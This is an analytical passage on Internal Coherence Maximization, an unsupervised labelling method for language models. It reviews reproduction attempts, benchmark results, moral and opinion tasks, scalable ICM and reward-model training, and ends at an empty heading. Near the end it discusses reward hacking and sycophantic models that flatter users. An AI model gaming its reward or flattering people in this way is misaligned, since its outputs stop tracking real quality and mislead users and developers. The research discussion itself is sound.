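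When Shrivastava and colleagues ran ICM on 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search took hours on four H200s, high-end Nvidia processors for AI. They found the computation prohibitive. They also tested a simpler method, which labeled 1,000 examples from the same dataset in about 40 minutes. Mahbub and colleagues report four to six hours for a single search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that adding labels one at a time is inefficient, and for larger datasets they use a variant that labels examples in parallel.

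### Attempts to reproduce the search

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the published results on Alpaca or the blog-authorship comparisons with the official ICM code. They compared the search's labels with the golden labels as it progressed. On Alpaca, accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then collapsed to about 46 percent before the search had finished a batch of 256 examples. On the authorship task, it peaked at around 65 percent and gradually fell to about 60.

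Wrong settings are an unlikely explanation, because the team confirmed with Wen and colleagues that its hyperparameters matched those behind the published results. Fabien Roger, who coauthored the ICM paper, also took part in the reproduction attempt. Other researchers told the team that they had run into similar problems.

The two declines may have different causes. If the search labels easy examples first, overall accuracy will fall as harder ones are added, even if the earlier labels stay the same. That could explain the slow decline from 65 to 60 percent on the authorship task. It explains the Alpaca decline less well, because accuracy should have stayed above 50 percent if the earlier labels had remained 75 percent correct and the model had guessed on the rest. The final 46 percent is close enough to 50 to be consistent with guessing, since the 256 mirrored comparisons contain only 128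 independent judgments. The search probably changed many labels that had been correct, although this argument would be weaker if accuracy peaked very early, when only a few examples had been labeled.

Stopping the search at 75 percent would require a validation set, a separate group of examples with known answers that shows when performance begins to fall. Stopping a training run at its best point in this way is common in machine learning and is called early stopping. But ICM is meant for tasks where nobody has reliable answers, so Shrivastava and colleagues considered it unfair to report the peak, especially since accuracy stayed high only briefly.

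The score can't replace a validation set, because it can keep rising while accuracy falls. This happens because some useless labelings are very predictable. A person could notice if every label had turned True, but a set with equal numbers of True and False labels and no contradictions would look fine even if only half the labels were right.

Wen and colleagues at first doubted their results, which seemed too good to be true. To check that golden labels had not leaked in, they repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran ICM on a new copy of the data with the labels removed. One coauthor also replicated the findings with separate code on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks make accidental use of the golden labels less likely, and the replication with separate code is some evidence that the method doesn't depend on one implementation. They don't explain why the released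 code fails on Alpaca. The revised version of the ICM paper, also from January 2026, does not discuss the failed reproduction.

Mahbub and colleagues had more success later that year. They used the same published settings, with $\alpha = 50$ and eight starting labels, for six models and four datasets. On their main model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, prompts with ICM labels worked about as well as prompts with golden labels. On one set of international survey questions, for example, accuracy was 71.7 percent with ICM labels and 71.2 percent with golden labels. This is good evidence that the search can produce useful labels. However, Shi Feng coauthored both papers and the datasets are different, so this is not an independent reproduction of the original results. The team also kept only the best-scoring of several runs, which may have filtered out some failures. They caution that several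 of the search's settings may need retuning for very different tasks.

In a small personal coding project, *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, mychiffonn left out the repair step and tested the method on 100 TruthfulQA examples. Accuracy ranged from 56 to 60 percent over four runs, below the roughly 65 percent reported there for a base model with no examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence that the repair step is important, because Wen and colleagues found only a moderate loss on TruthfulQA when they removed logical consistency altogether, and mychiffonn also used different models. With only 100 examples, a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

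Other programmers have written their own versions of ICM but published no accuracy figures with the code. *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) Implementation* (ericflo, 2025) keeps the paper's settings. *Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)* (codelion, 2025) has different defaults: 20 starting labels, an $\alpha$ of 100 and an initial temperature of 3. If it uses the summed score and the same acceptance rule, these defaults make the search much stricter. A label with probability 0.90 that doesn't help the others would have a 3 percent chance of acceptance at the first step, compared with 59 percent under the original settings. An article by codelion, *Unsupervised Model Improvement via Internal Coherence Maximization* (2025), claims better results than human-supervised methods. It combines ICM with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a reward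 model, so it tests a different procedure from the one Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reproduce.

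## Accuracy on truthfulness, mathematics, preference and authorship tasks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks in which a pretrained Llama 3.1 model judges whether a claim is true. In mathematics, truthfulness and authorship, the model's accuracy with ICM labels was within about one percentage point of its accuracy with golden labels. Alpaca, the helpfulness task, has no golden labels for training, so they compared ICM labels with human labels, and accuracy was 2.5 points higher with ICM.

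The table gives accuracy in percent. The zero-shot column gives the base model's accuracy with no labeled examples. Guessing would score about 50 on each task.

| Task | Llama 3.1 model | Training examples | Test examples | Zero-shot | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 8B | 2,560 | 2,971 | 48 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 70B | 2,560 | 1,000 | 60 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
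| Alpaca (preference) | 70B | 2,048 | 933 | 50 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |
| Blog authorship | 70B | – | – | about 65 | 79.7 | 80.5 (golden) |

The original search probably worked in batches, because the training sizes are all multiples of 256 and Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on batches of 256. Even at one step per label, a single search over all 2,560 examples would need about 3.3 million runs of the model, compared with about 329,000 for ten batches of 256.

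Accuracy with golden labels is the ceiling in these comparisons, and it depends on how many labels are used. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many labeled training examples as Wen and colleagues used. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 golden labels instead of about 2,000, accuracy rose by roughly 10 points. The simpler unsupervised methods they tested gained less from the extra data, and in most cases gained nothing. They suspect that the larger training runs teach the model something new, which no elicitation method could match. They didn't test ICM at that size, so its near-ties with golden labels were measured only with about 2,000 training examples.

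The trailing space in the published prompts may have lowered every score in the table. ICM and golden labels presumably shared a prompt format, so the space doesn't obviously favor one over the other, but it makes comparisons between ICM's published scores and those of methods that use the corrected prompt unfair. Shrivastava and colleagues wanted to rerun ICM without the space but couldn't because they had trouble reproducing the search.

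They also describe the conditions as idealized. The training sets have roughly equal numbers of True and False examples, every example has an objective answer, and no common feature is more salient than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that all the existing methods it covers perform significantly worse on datasets without these advantages.

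### Mathematics

Wen and colleagues sampled the GSM8K solutions from language models, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each was correct. They set the golden labels by checking each final answer and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the intermediate steps with GSM8K's own solution.

If Claude made systematic mistakes, they would slightly favor the golden labels in this comparison, because a model trained on those labels can learn the mistakes and a model trained on ICM labels can't. The gap is only 1.1 points, or about 33 of the 2,971 test solutions, so such mistakes could account for some of it.

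ICM raised accuracy from 48 percent to 77.0 percent, closing about 96 percent of the gap to the golden result of 78.1 percent. The golden result probably isn't the limit of what the model can do on these problems, because the prompt ends with "I think this Claim is" and the model has to give its verdict immediately, without redoing the arithmetic in writing. It might do considerably better if it worked through each problem first.

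### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA lists several answers to each question, and the 70-billion-parameter model judges them one at a time against the benchmark's own reference answers. ICM's accuracy of 90.9 percent is only 11 test items short of the golden result, but the description "unsupervised" is also most doubtful on this task. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule requires two answers to a question to have the same label exactly when their golden labels match.

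That rule supplies much of the information in the labels. A question with six answers can be labeled in $2^6 = 64$ ways without the rule, but in only two ways once the groups are fixed, because labeling one answer determines the labels of all the others. The grouping therefore supplies five of the six bits in the golden labels, and the search only has to determine which group is true.

The groups also let the model's better guesses correct its worse ones. If it judged each of the six answers correctly 75 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, a majority vote within the groups would label the whole question correctly about 90 percent of the time. The actual gain is likely to be smaller, since misunderstanding a question tends to cause errors on several of its answers. The search chooses between two complete labelings by their total score, which has a similar effect to a vote.

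Shrivastava and colleagues say in a footnote that leakage may explain some of the TruthfulQA performance. When Wen and colleagues removed logical consistency, which also removes the groups, TruthfulQA accuracy fell only moderately, which suggests that the effect is limited. The leak is also confined to the training labels, because the finished model judges each test answer separately. Still, the gap between 90.9 and 92.0 is so small that even a moderate loss would give golden labels a clear win.

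Wen and colleagues' rerun on an unlabeled copy of the data wouldn't necessarily have caught this. If the copy still recorded which answers belonged together, it kept most of the information.

Wen and colleagues also compared model sizes on TruthfulQA. ICM did moderately worse than golden labels with the 8-billion-parameter model, and about as well with the 70-billion-parameter model. They take this as a sign that ICM improves with the pretrained model's ability, which makes sense if the method only draws out what the model learned in pretraining. But this is one comparison of two models on one benchmark, and the leak could produce the same pattern. A larger model is more likely to assign high confidence to at least one answer to each question, and under this rule one confident answer is enough to label the rest.

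### Preferences between answers

Each comparison of two responses in the Alpaca training set has a label from one crowd worker. For the test set, Wen and colleagues took the majority vote of four human labels. "Beats human labels" therefore means that a model that learned from ICM labels predicted these majority votes better than a model that learned from single workers' labels.

A majority vote can be much more reliable than the individual labels it combines. If each annotator independently picks the better response 70 percent of the time, a majority of four, leaving out ties, is right about 89 percent of the time. In this example, the human-label model would be trained on labels of which almost a third are wrong, then tested against labels that are mostly right. It could still do fairly well, because random errors partly cancel out over 2,000 examples, but it would have a real disadvantage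 that careful annotation would remove.

The reference is still a human vote, so this result can't show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do. If the model rejected a response for a flaw that most raters missed, the test would count that as an error.

The Alpaca result seems the least secure of the four. The 2.5-point difference is small, about 23 of 933 test items. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the items, it would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, and differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Alpaca is also one of the two tasks on which Shrivastava and colleagues saw the official code's labels deteriorate, and they found that much simpler methods reach similar accuracy on it.

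### Blog authorship

Wen and colleagues chose the authorship task because they wanted one that models do far better than people. Each pair of posts, one by a man and one by a woman, comes from the Blog Authorship Corpus, an academic dataset in which bloggers reported their own gender. Wen and colleagues stress that they have no interest in making models better at guessing gender and only want to study an existing ability.

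Five annotators hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, provided the measure of human performance. All were native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing. They labeled 100 test examples with 60 percent accuracy and 48 training examples with 53.8 percent accuracy. The second figure is probably the annotators' average accuracy rather than the accuracy of their majority vote. It matches 129 correct out of 240 individual judgments (five for each example), but no whole number of correct answers out of 48, since 25 would be 52.1 percent and 26 would be 54.2 percent.

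With only 100 test examples, the human score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. ICM's 79.7 percent is clearly above that range, so the model is much better than these five people at the task.

The test of whether ICM labels are better than human labels for prompting a model was easy to pass, because the human labels came from the 48 training examples, on which the annotators did little better than chance. Shrivastava and colleagues found that putting randomly labeled examples in the prompt made the model significantly worse at this task than giving it no examples, and nearly random human labels could easily do the same. The comparison fits the situation ICM is meant for, in which people can't do the task, but labels from people who can do it would be a much stronger baseline.

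The more important objection is that the paper's zero-shot baseline may be too low. Shrivastava and colleagues report that the paper's zero-shot accuracy on this task was about 65 percent, but they measured about 75. Their golden result was also slightly lower, at about 78 percent instead of 80. ICM closes nearly all of a 15-point gap in the original figures, but in the newer ones the gap is only about 3 points. They don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the prompt format may be part of the reason.

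If the newer figures are right, the base model was already much more accurate than the annotators before any elicitation. That would support the idea that pretrained models contain such abilities, but it would leave much less for ICM to contribute. The team's attempt to reproduce the search didn't confirm the 79.7 figure.

### Chat models, CCS and GPT-4o

Wen and colleagues gave the base model a prompt that Anthropic had optimized to make pretrained models behave like assistants. They also tested the chat versions of the Llama models, which Meta had post-trained with large amounts of human feedback. To indicate the scale, they cite the earlier Llama 2 chat models, which learned from nearly 30,000 demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments. ICM beat the chat models by a large margin on mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness.

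The paper argues that this is impressive because all three benchmarks are popular, so developers have probably optimized their chat models for them. In their blog summary, Wen and colleagues say more cautiously that, as far as they know, nobody trained the Llama chat model directly on these tasks. GSM8K normally tests whether a model can solve the problems, and a chat model that solves them well may have little practice in giving a one-word verdict on someone else's solution. The chat model also saw no labeled examples, whereas the ICM model had many examples of the exact format. Part of ICM's advantage could therefore come from showing the model what the task is.

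The revision also compares ICM with labels from GPT-4o. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and many developers without human labels would use it today. GPT-4o learned from human feedback, so its labels include indirect human supervision. Distillation is a useful practical baseline, but it wouldn't be available for the tasks that motivate ICM, where no existing model has had reliable supervision.

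Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a closer comparison because it also uses no labels. Wen and colleagues describe it as moderately better than zero-shot prompting and significantly worse than supervised methods. They attribute ICM's advantage over CCS to mutual predictability.

A test by Shrivastava and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this explanation. They built a version of ICM that, like CCS, uses a model's activations instead of its output. It looks for consistent labels that a probe can predict well on examples left out of its training. On a few simple datasets, this probe performed about as well as CCS, and both often came close to the supervised ceiling. In hindsight, they found this unsurprising because both methods favor a direction that separates the two groups of examples by a wide margin. If mutual predictability gives no advantage over CCS when both use activations, ICM's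 better benchmark results may come more from prompting a model than from its score.

### Whether the models had already seen the answers

TruthfulQA and GSM8K are public, so their answers may have been in the text that Meta used to pretrain the Llama models, a problem called data contamination. Wen and colleagues can't check this directly because they don't have access to that text, but they give four reasons to worry less about it.

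"Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models" points out that the base models score close to chance with no examples in the prompt. This is weak evidence against memorization, because the premise of ICM is that a model can score near chance on a task and still have the relevant knowledge. Memorized answers could stay hidden in the same way until suitable examples brought them out. The low zero-shot scores may also be partly due to the trailing space.

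Wen and colleagues also changed the format of both benchmarks to true-or-false judgments. This makes memorization somewhat less useful on GSM8K, since the solutions are new samples from language models, although remembering a problem's final number would still help a model judge them. The change helps less on TruthfulQA, where the answers are the benchmark's own. A model that had memorized the lists of true and false answers would only need to recall which list each answer came from.

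Their most relevant evidence concerns the Llama models behind the four results. Earlier work found that Alibaba's Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, which suggests that they had already seen the test data. Llama models don't show this effect, which is indirect evidence that they hadn't. The remaining reply, that Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text didn't include the production data used in the reward-model experiments, has no bearing on the Llama results.

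Contamination wouldn't easily explain why ICM comes so close to golden labels, because it would help both models. But contamination would change what the result means for harder problems, since a method that draws out published answers might not help with questions nobody has answered.

### Moral judgments

In January 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to three collections of moral claims to test whether a base model already has some capacity for moral judgment that ICM can bring out. The four base models they used were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B.

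Alizadeh and colleagues sampled 2,024 of the roughly 1.7 million crowd-worker judgments of everyday situations in the Commonsense Norm Bank. ICM labels were at least 81 percent accurate for all four models. With no examples, the smallest Llama model was only slightly better than chance, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored about 75 percent. ICM also beat the chat versions of the models, even when their prompts included many human-labeled examples. Fine-tuning a base model on its own ICM labels improved accuracy a little further, and for three of the four models it slightly beat fine-tuning on human labels. However, Alizadeh and colleagues describe the human-label baseline as a fine-tuned chat model, so the difference may be partly due to the starting models rather than the labels alone.

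The second collection, ETHICS, has short scenarios grouped by moral theory. In one, a speaker fed a neighbor's dog expired meat, and the claim is that this was clearly wrong. Alizadeh and colleagues tested four of the five categories in ETHICS. Their text gives the sample size as 2,024, but their table lists 4,096 items, 1,024 per category.

| ETHICS category | Model | Zero-shot, base model (%) | ICM (%) |
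|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 |
| Commonsense morality | Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58 | 80 |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | below 80 | 94 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49 | 60 |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 82 |

Fine-tuning on human labels did better than the raw ICM labels here, though a further round of fine-tuning on the ICM labels closed the gap on most tasks. Utilitarianism was the hardest category for every model. Each item requires choosing the more pleasant of two events, such as playing hide and seek with a younger brother who giggles and smiles every time he is caught, or with one who gets tired enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of weighing consequences, but some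 of these pairs may also be nearly equal in pleasantness.

Accuracy has a less clear meaning for these claims than for arithmetic. The Norm Bank's creators describe it as a record of what their participants thought, and explicitly not as a standard of what is right. The ETHICS labels come from English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and some longer cases come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. ETHICS's creators kept only items on which the raters largely agreed, for instance four out of five. The Norm Bank includes the commonsense part of ETHICS.

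A label in these tests counts as correct if most people in a particular group would choose it, and many of the disputed cases have been removed. A base model learns to predict what people write, so it should be good at this kind of judgment whether or not it has any moral understanding. High accuracy shows that ICM can draw out common opinion. If common opinion on some question were mistaken, the model would score higher on these benchmarks by repeating the mistake.

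When there is no benchmark to match, the labels may not be about right and wrong. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum post, who had been replicating the method, ran it on a dataset of everyday dilemmas and regularly asked the model to explain its labels. By about halfway through the run, the explanations had settled on a contrast between restraint and self-care on one side and assertive, duty-bound risk-taking on the other. This is one informal run, and a model's explanation of its labels may not match how it chose them. But a reasonable person might approve of either side of that contrast, so neither corresponds to "wrong".

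The third collection tests for social bias. It combines 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements such as "women have the right to equal pay". A model makes an error when it fails to affirm the right. On average, base models erred on 11.97 percent of the statements and chat models on 9.85 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for ICM. The reductions were largest for categories such as race, appearance and socioeconomic status, and smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. All the models made fewer errors when the statement said people *should have* the right.

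Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that ICM reduces bias, but the test has a serious weakness for this method. If the right answer is always to affirm, a model that labels every statement True makes no errors, and mutual predictability tends to favor that same degenerate labeling. ICM would therefore look less biased if it simply pushed the labels toward uniformity. Adding statements that should be labeled False, such as claims that some group should *not* have a right, would distinguish this effect from a real reduction in bias.

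The wording is also ambiguous. "Women have the right to equal pay" can mean that women are morally entitled to it or that the law where they live guarantees it. The legal claim is false in some places, so a model that answers False may be describing the world accurately. Models make fewer errors when the statement uses "should", which fits this explanation at least as well as Alizadeh and colleagues' suggestion that models have learned people's aspirations against bias.

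### Opinions of countries and political groups

Mahbub and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by naming the group in the claim. One of their items pairs a survey question about parenting with the claim that most Republicans would answer that men and women are basically different. People who disagree on the question itself could still agree on whether the claim is true, because it is about what a survey found.

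A base model produced the ICM labels, and the chat version of the same model answered new questions with those labels in its prompt. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on questions about American political groups was 81.9 percent with ICM labels, 81.0 percent with golden labels and 69.5 percent with no examples. Accuracy at predicting which of two responses a certain type of user would prefer was 78.7 percent with ICM labels and 79.2 percent with golden labels. In another test, the model wrote free-form answers on political topics, and an AI judge rated how well they represented each group on a five-point scale. The answers scored 4.29 with ICM labels and 4.44 with golden labels.

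The averages include some failures. On the international survey, ICM labels gave no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and accuracy for Brazil fell. Democrats and Republicans became easier to predict but independents didn't, perhaps because independents have less in common with one another. On the international questions, every model except the largest Llama improved only about half to two-thirds as much with ICM labels as with golden labels. The smallest model, OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, did worse with ICM labels than with no examples on three of the four datasets.

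Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether the labels help because they are accurate or because they fit together. They randomly changed the ICM labels while keeping the share of correct ones the same, which made the set less coherent. The original labels did better on all four datasets, but the size of their advantage on the international survey is uncertain. The text reports roughly eight points, with the altered labels at the zero-shot level of 63.9 percent. The fold-by-fold results average 67.0 percent for the altered labels and 71.7 for ICM, a difference of less than five points.

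For countries where ICM did badly, they added a few human labels on the questions where the model was least confident, then reran the search with those labels fixed. With four labels, test accuracy for Nigeria was 70 percent, compared with 42 percent when they chose the four questions at random. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because it is large for only four labels and the data cover only 180 questions across 13 countries.

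## Training reward models and an assistant on the labels

The basic search (Algorithm 1) puts all the labeled examples in one prompt. A hundred or more true-or-false claims can fit, but Wen and colleagues say that each example in the data companies use to train commercial assistants can take up thousands of tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, 128 examples would fill a prompt of 256,000 tokens. A set of 5,000 would need ten million, so the basic search can't score it. When Wen and colleagues announced the method in 2025, they listed long inputs as one of its two important limitations.

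The search would also take far too long, because labeling 5,000 examples would need about 12.5 million runs of the model, even at one step per label. Scalable ICM, the variant in the 2026 revision of the paper, instead measures mutual predictability through fine-tuning and labels many examples at once.

### Scalable ICM

If a model learns from labeled examples by training on them, the examples no longer have to fit in its prompt. But exact mutual predictability would then require a separate model for every example, each trained on all the other examples. Scalable ICM uses an approximation. It splits the dataset $D$ at random into $F$ parts, called folds, and trains one model for each fold on everything outside that fold:

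$$P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) \approx P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus D_{t_i}\big)$$

Here $D_{t_i}$ is the fold that contains example $i$. Each label's prediction now leaves out the example's whole fold instead of only the example itself, so one model can predict all the labels in a fold.

Suppose there are 5,000 preference pairs, each made up of a request and two responses, A and B, and five folds of 1,000 pairs. As in the smaller comparison tasks, each pair produces two mirrored claims, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Algorithm 3 then works as follows:

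1. The pretrained model labels all the claims zero-shot, and a repair procedure (Algorithm 4) removes the contradictions.
2. The algorithm divides the pairs at random into five folds, keeping mirrored claims together.
3. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on the other 4,000 pairs and has that copy relabel the 1,000 pairs in the fold.
4. Algorithm 4 repairs any contradictions among the new labels.
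5. The new labels from all five folds replace the old ones, and the model trains on the complete set.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a chosen number of rounds, with a new random split each time.

Mirrored claims have to stay together because each one reveals the other's label. A model trained on "A is better than B" with the label True could label the reversed claim False without considering either response. The old label would then persist through every round, even if it was wrong.

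Algorithm 4 goes through each group of related claims, finds the label the model is most confident about, and changes the other labels to agree with it. Suppose the pretrained model gives "A is better" a 0.70 probability of being True and "B is better" a 0.60 probability. The model would label both True, so the algorithm would keep the first label and change the second to False. After training on the other folds, the model might give the same two claims probabilities of 0.60 and 0.85. It would again label both True, but the algorithm would now keep the label for "B is better" and change the other to False, reversing the preference.

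Wen and colleagues use this simpler rule of following the most confident label because scoring every permitted combination, as the basic search does, would require fine-tuning a separate model for each one. The rule loses very little for mirrored pairs, where exactly one of two claims must be True, because the most confident label always belongs to the more probable combination as long as the model judges the two claims separately. In larger groups the two approaches can give different results. For example, one label at 0.90 would override five related labels at 0.80 that conflict with it, although the five together are much stronger evidence.

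In mathematics, two different answers to the same problem can't both be True. If the most confident label in a group is False, this rule allows either label for the remaining answers, and the pseudocode includes no method for choosing between them. The pseudocode also compares each label only with the most confident one, so two other answers that contradict each other could both stay True.

Wen and colleagues give the number of fine-tuning runs as $|D|/F$, the size of the dataset divided by the number of folds, but their pseudocode has one training run per fold. With 5,000 pairs and five folds, $|D|/F$ is 1,000, which is the number of pairs in a fold. The algorithm needs only five runs to relabel everything, plus one on the complete set at the end of the round. The formula also wrongly implies that more folds would mean fewer runs. Five relabeling runs per round is far fewer than the 5,000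 needed to leave out one pair at a time.

Unlike the basic search, scalable ICM never calculates the total score $U(D)$, so it has no temperature and no step that rejects a label. Each round replaces the old labels with new predictions, and nothing guarantees that the new set is more coherent. The method is close to the pseudo-labeling that Lee proposed in 2013, except that it uses no real labels and each model relabels only examples outside its own training set.

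The pseudocode may undermine that last safeguard. Each round ends by training the model on the complete set, and the next round's fold models start from the resulting weights. From the second round on, each fold model would therefore already have been trained on labels for the examples it is about to relabel, and would tend to repeat them. Restarting from the original pretrained weights would solve the problem, and the working code may well do that.

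Scalable ICM starts from a full set of zero-shot labels, which is also surprising because in preliminary tests, starting the basic search that way often left it stuck on a poor solution. Fine-tuning on 4,000 pairs may average out random mistakes better than a prompt can. But it wouldn't average out a systematic mistake, such as a preference for longer responses, because the fold models would learn that preference from the starting labels and apply it when they relabel.

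### The reward models

The finished labels serve as training data for a reward model. Developers usually train such a model to give each response a score $r$, with the difference between two scores determining the probability that one response is better:

$$P(A \text{ better than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 512 and on 5,000 preference pairs, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 4 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same data with production-grade human labels, the quality Anthropic uses for its commercial models.

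They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench*, a catalog page for the benchmark, lists 2,733 items covering chat, safety and reasoning. It marks the benchmark as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Saturation matters little here because the ICM reward models scored between 0.63 and 0.79, where guessing would score 0.5.

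| Pretrained model | ICM, 512 pairs | ICM, 5,000 pairs | 512 human labels (inferred) | 5,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.54 to 0.60 | slightly below ICM |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 to 0.75 | above ICM |

Wen and colleagues report that ICM with 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% with Haiku and by 6% with Sonnet. The inferred column is based on these margins. The paper doesn't specify whether they are percentage points or relative gains, so the column gives the range between the two readings.

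These leads come from comparisons that used ten times as many ICM labels as human labels. That is reasonable if human labels are scarce and unlabeled data is plentiful, which is the situation the method is meant for, but it doesn't show that an ICM label is worth more than a human label. On 512 pairs, Haiku did better with ICM labels by somewhere between 3 and 9 points, while Sonnet did about equally well with either kind. Nearly all of Sonnet's lead therefore seems to come from the larger amount of data.

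When trained on 5,000 pairs each, the reward model using ICM labels scored slightly higher than the one using human labels with Haiku, but lower with Sonnet. Wen and colleagues traced much of Sonnet's deficit to two difficult parts of the benchmark, Chat-hard and Math-debiased. Most of the reward models scored near chance on these, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. They find this unsurprising, since an unsupervised method can't exceed what the pretrained model already knows, and human labels for subjects like mathematics can be very good.

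Alternatively, the human labels may have brought out an ability that Sonnet already had, since five thousand labels are not many for teaching a large model a new skill. If so, ICM missed something it was designed to find. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. A better pretrained model would solve the problem if Sonnet lacked the ability, but might not if the ability was present but not salient.

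Wen and colleagues still expect unsupervised methods to outperform human labels with future models that are far better than people at the tasks. This depends on human labels getting worse relative to the model's own judgment. The two Claude models tested here don't show such a trend, because ICM had a small lead over human labels with the weaker model and fell behind them with the stronger one. On TruthfulQA, ICM came closer to the golden result with the larger Llama model than with the smaller one, so the evidence on scale is mixed. Both Claude models were presumably also well within the range where careful annotators can judge their answers.

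They also point out that the supply of unlabeled data is practically unlimited, so a reward model could train on far more than 5,000 pairs. Going from 512 to 5,000 pairs raised ICM's accuracy by five or six points for both models, but how much further it would rise is uncertain. Training on more human labels would probably help too, as training on more golden labels did when Shrivastava and colleagues tried much larger training sets.

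### The assistant

A reward model is useful only if training against it produces a good assistant, so Wen and colleagues trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, using two Sonnet-based reward models, one trained on ICM labels for 5,000 pairs and one on human labels. ICM's only description of good behavior was the claim it had to evaluate, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".

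Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks. An episode is typically one answer and the score it gets from the reward model. Both assistants then answered the RewardBench prompts. A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, scored their responses.

The assistants did equally well on average. The one trained with ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety. It scored lower on mathematics and code, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the high quality of the human labels for problems with definite answers. It also learned faster, for example 2.5 times as fast on the Chat and Chat-hard prompts. If that refers to the number of episodes needed to reach a given score, it would have needed 100,000 episodes to reach the score that the other assistant reached after 250,000.

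The Chat-hard result is odd because the ICM reward model apparently had close to chance accuracy on that part of the benchmark, yet the assistant trained against it improved quickly on the same prompts. One possible reason is that a benchmark can pair responses that are hard to tell apart, while an assistant early in training produces answers that vary widely in quality, and a rough reward model may be enough to sort those. Another possibility is that the ICM reward model and the Opus model both rate answers higher for some feature that is easy to produce.

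The scores can't rule this out, because the final judge is also a trained reward model. Suppose the reward model used in training gives a response the score $q + b + e$, where $q$ is the response's real quality, $b$ is a bias that the Opus model shares, and $e$ is an error that it doesn't share. Reinforcement learning increases the sum, whichever part the increase comes from. If the assistant had only learned to exploit $e$, the Opus model's score wouldn't rise, so the experiment protects against that failure. But the Opus model's score would rise whether the assistant had increased $q$ or $b$, so it can't distinguish between them.

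The models could plausibly share biases, such as favoring confident or neatly formatted answers, because they all come from one company and probably learned from similar text. But some of the overlap should work against ICM, because a production reward model has presumably learned from human preferences like those in the baseline's labels and so may score the human-supervised assistant higher. Equal average scores from such a judge are therefore somewhat better evidence for ICM than equal average scores from a neutral one.

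The comparison is also weak evidence of how well either assistant performs in absolute terms. A baseline built with 5,000 human labels is much weaker than a fully trained commercial assistant. For mathematics and code, checking final answers and running the programs would have been more informative than the Opus model's judgments. People could have rated the chat responses without knowing which assistant wrote them, although human ratings have their own weaknesses, which motivated the project.

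### Overconfident rewards

A commenter on Wen and colleagues' forum post worried that unsupervised reward models might be poorly calibrated. If a reward model is well calibrated, the responses it gives an 80 percent chance of being better are in fact better about 80 percent of the time. The commenter argued that overconfidence could encourage reward hacking, in which an assistant finds responses that score well without being good. Developers might prevent this by reducing the reward when the reward model is uncertain, but that requires reliable probabilities. Checking those requires some examples with known answers, so the method would no longer be fully unsupervised.

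Another commenter doubted that calibration matters much. Reward hacking usually happens because a reward model ranks bad responses above good ones, and multiplying all its scores by a constant leaves the ranking unchanged. The commenter predicted that no such rescaling would have stopped OpenAI from building sycophantic models, which flatter users and agree with them too readily.

This seems right about the ranking, but the scale of the scores can matter during training. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The assistant then maximizes $r - \beta K$, where $r$ is the score, $K$ measures how far the assistant has moved, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If every score doubles, the penalty has half as much influence, and the assistant can move further from the original model to maximize a flawed reward. Developers who notice this can correct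 it by doubling $\beta$.

Training a reward model on ICM's labels may make it more likely to be overconfident. Real preference labels include close calls that sensible people disagree on, and a reward model trained on them learns to give such pairs similar scores. ICM chooses labels that a model can predict, so its labels probably make the comparisons look more clear-cut than they are. If the reward model is overconfident only about close calls, rescaling its scores would not correct the problem.

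### How the claim changed between the two versions

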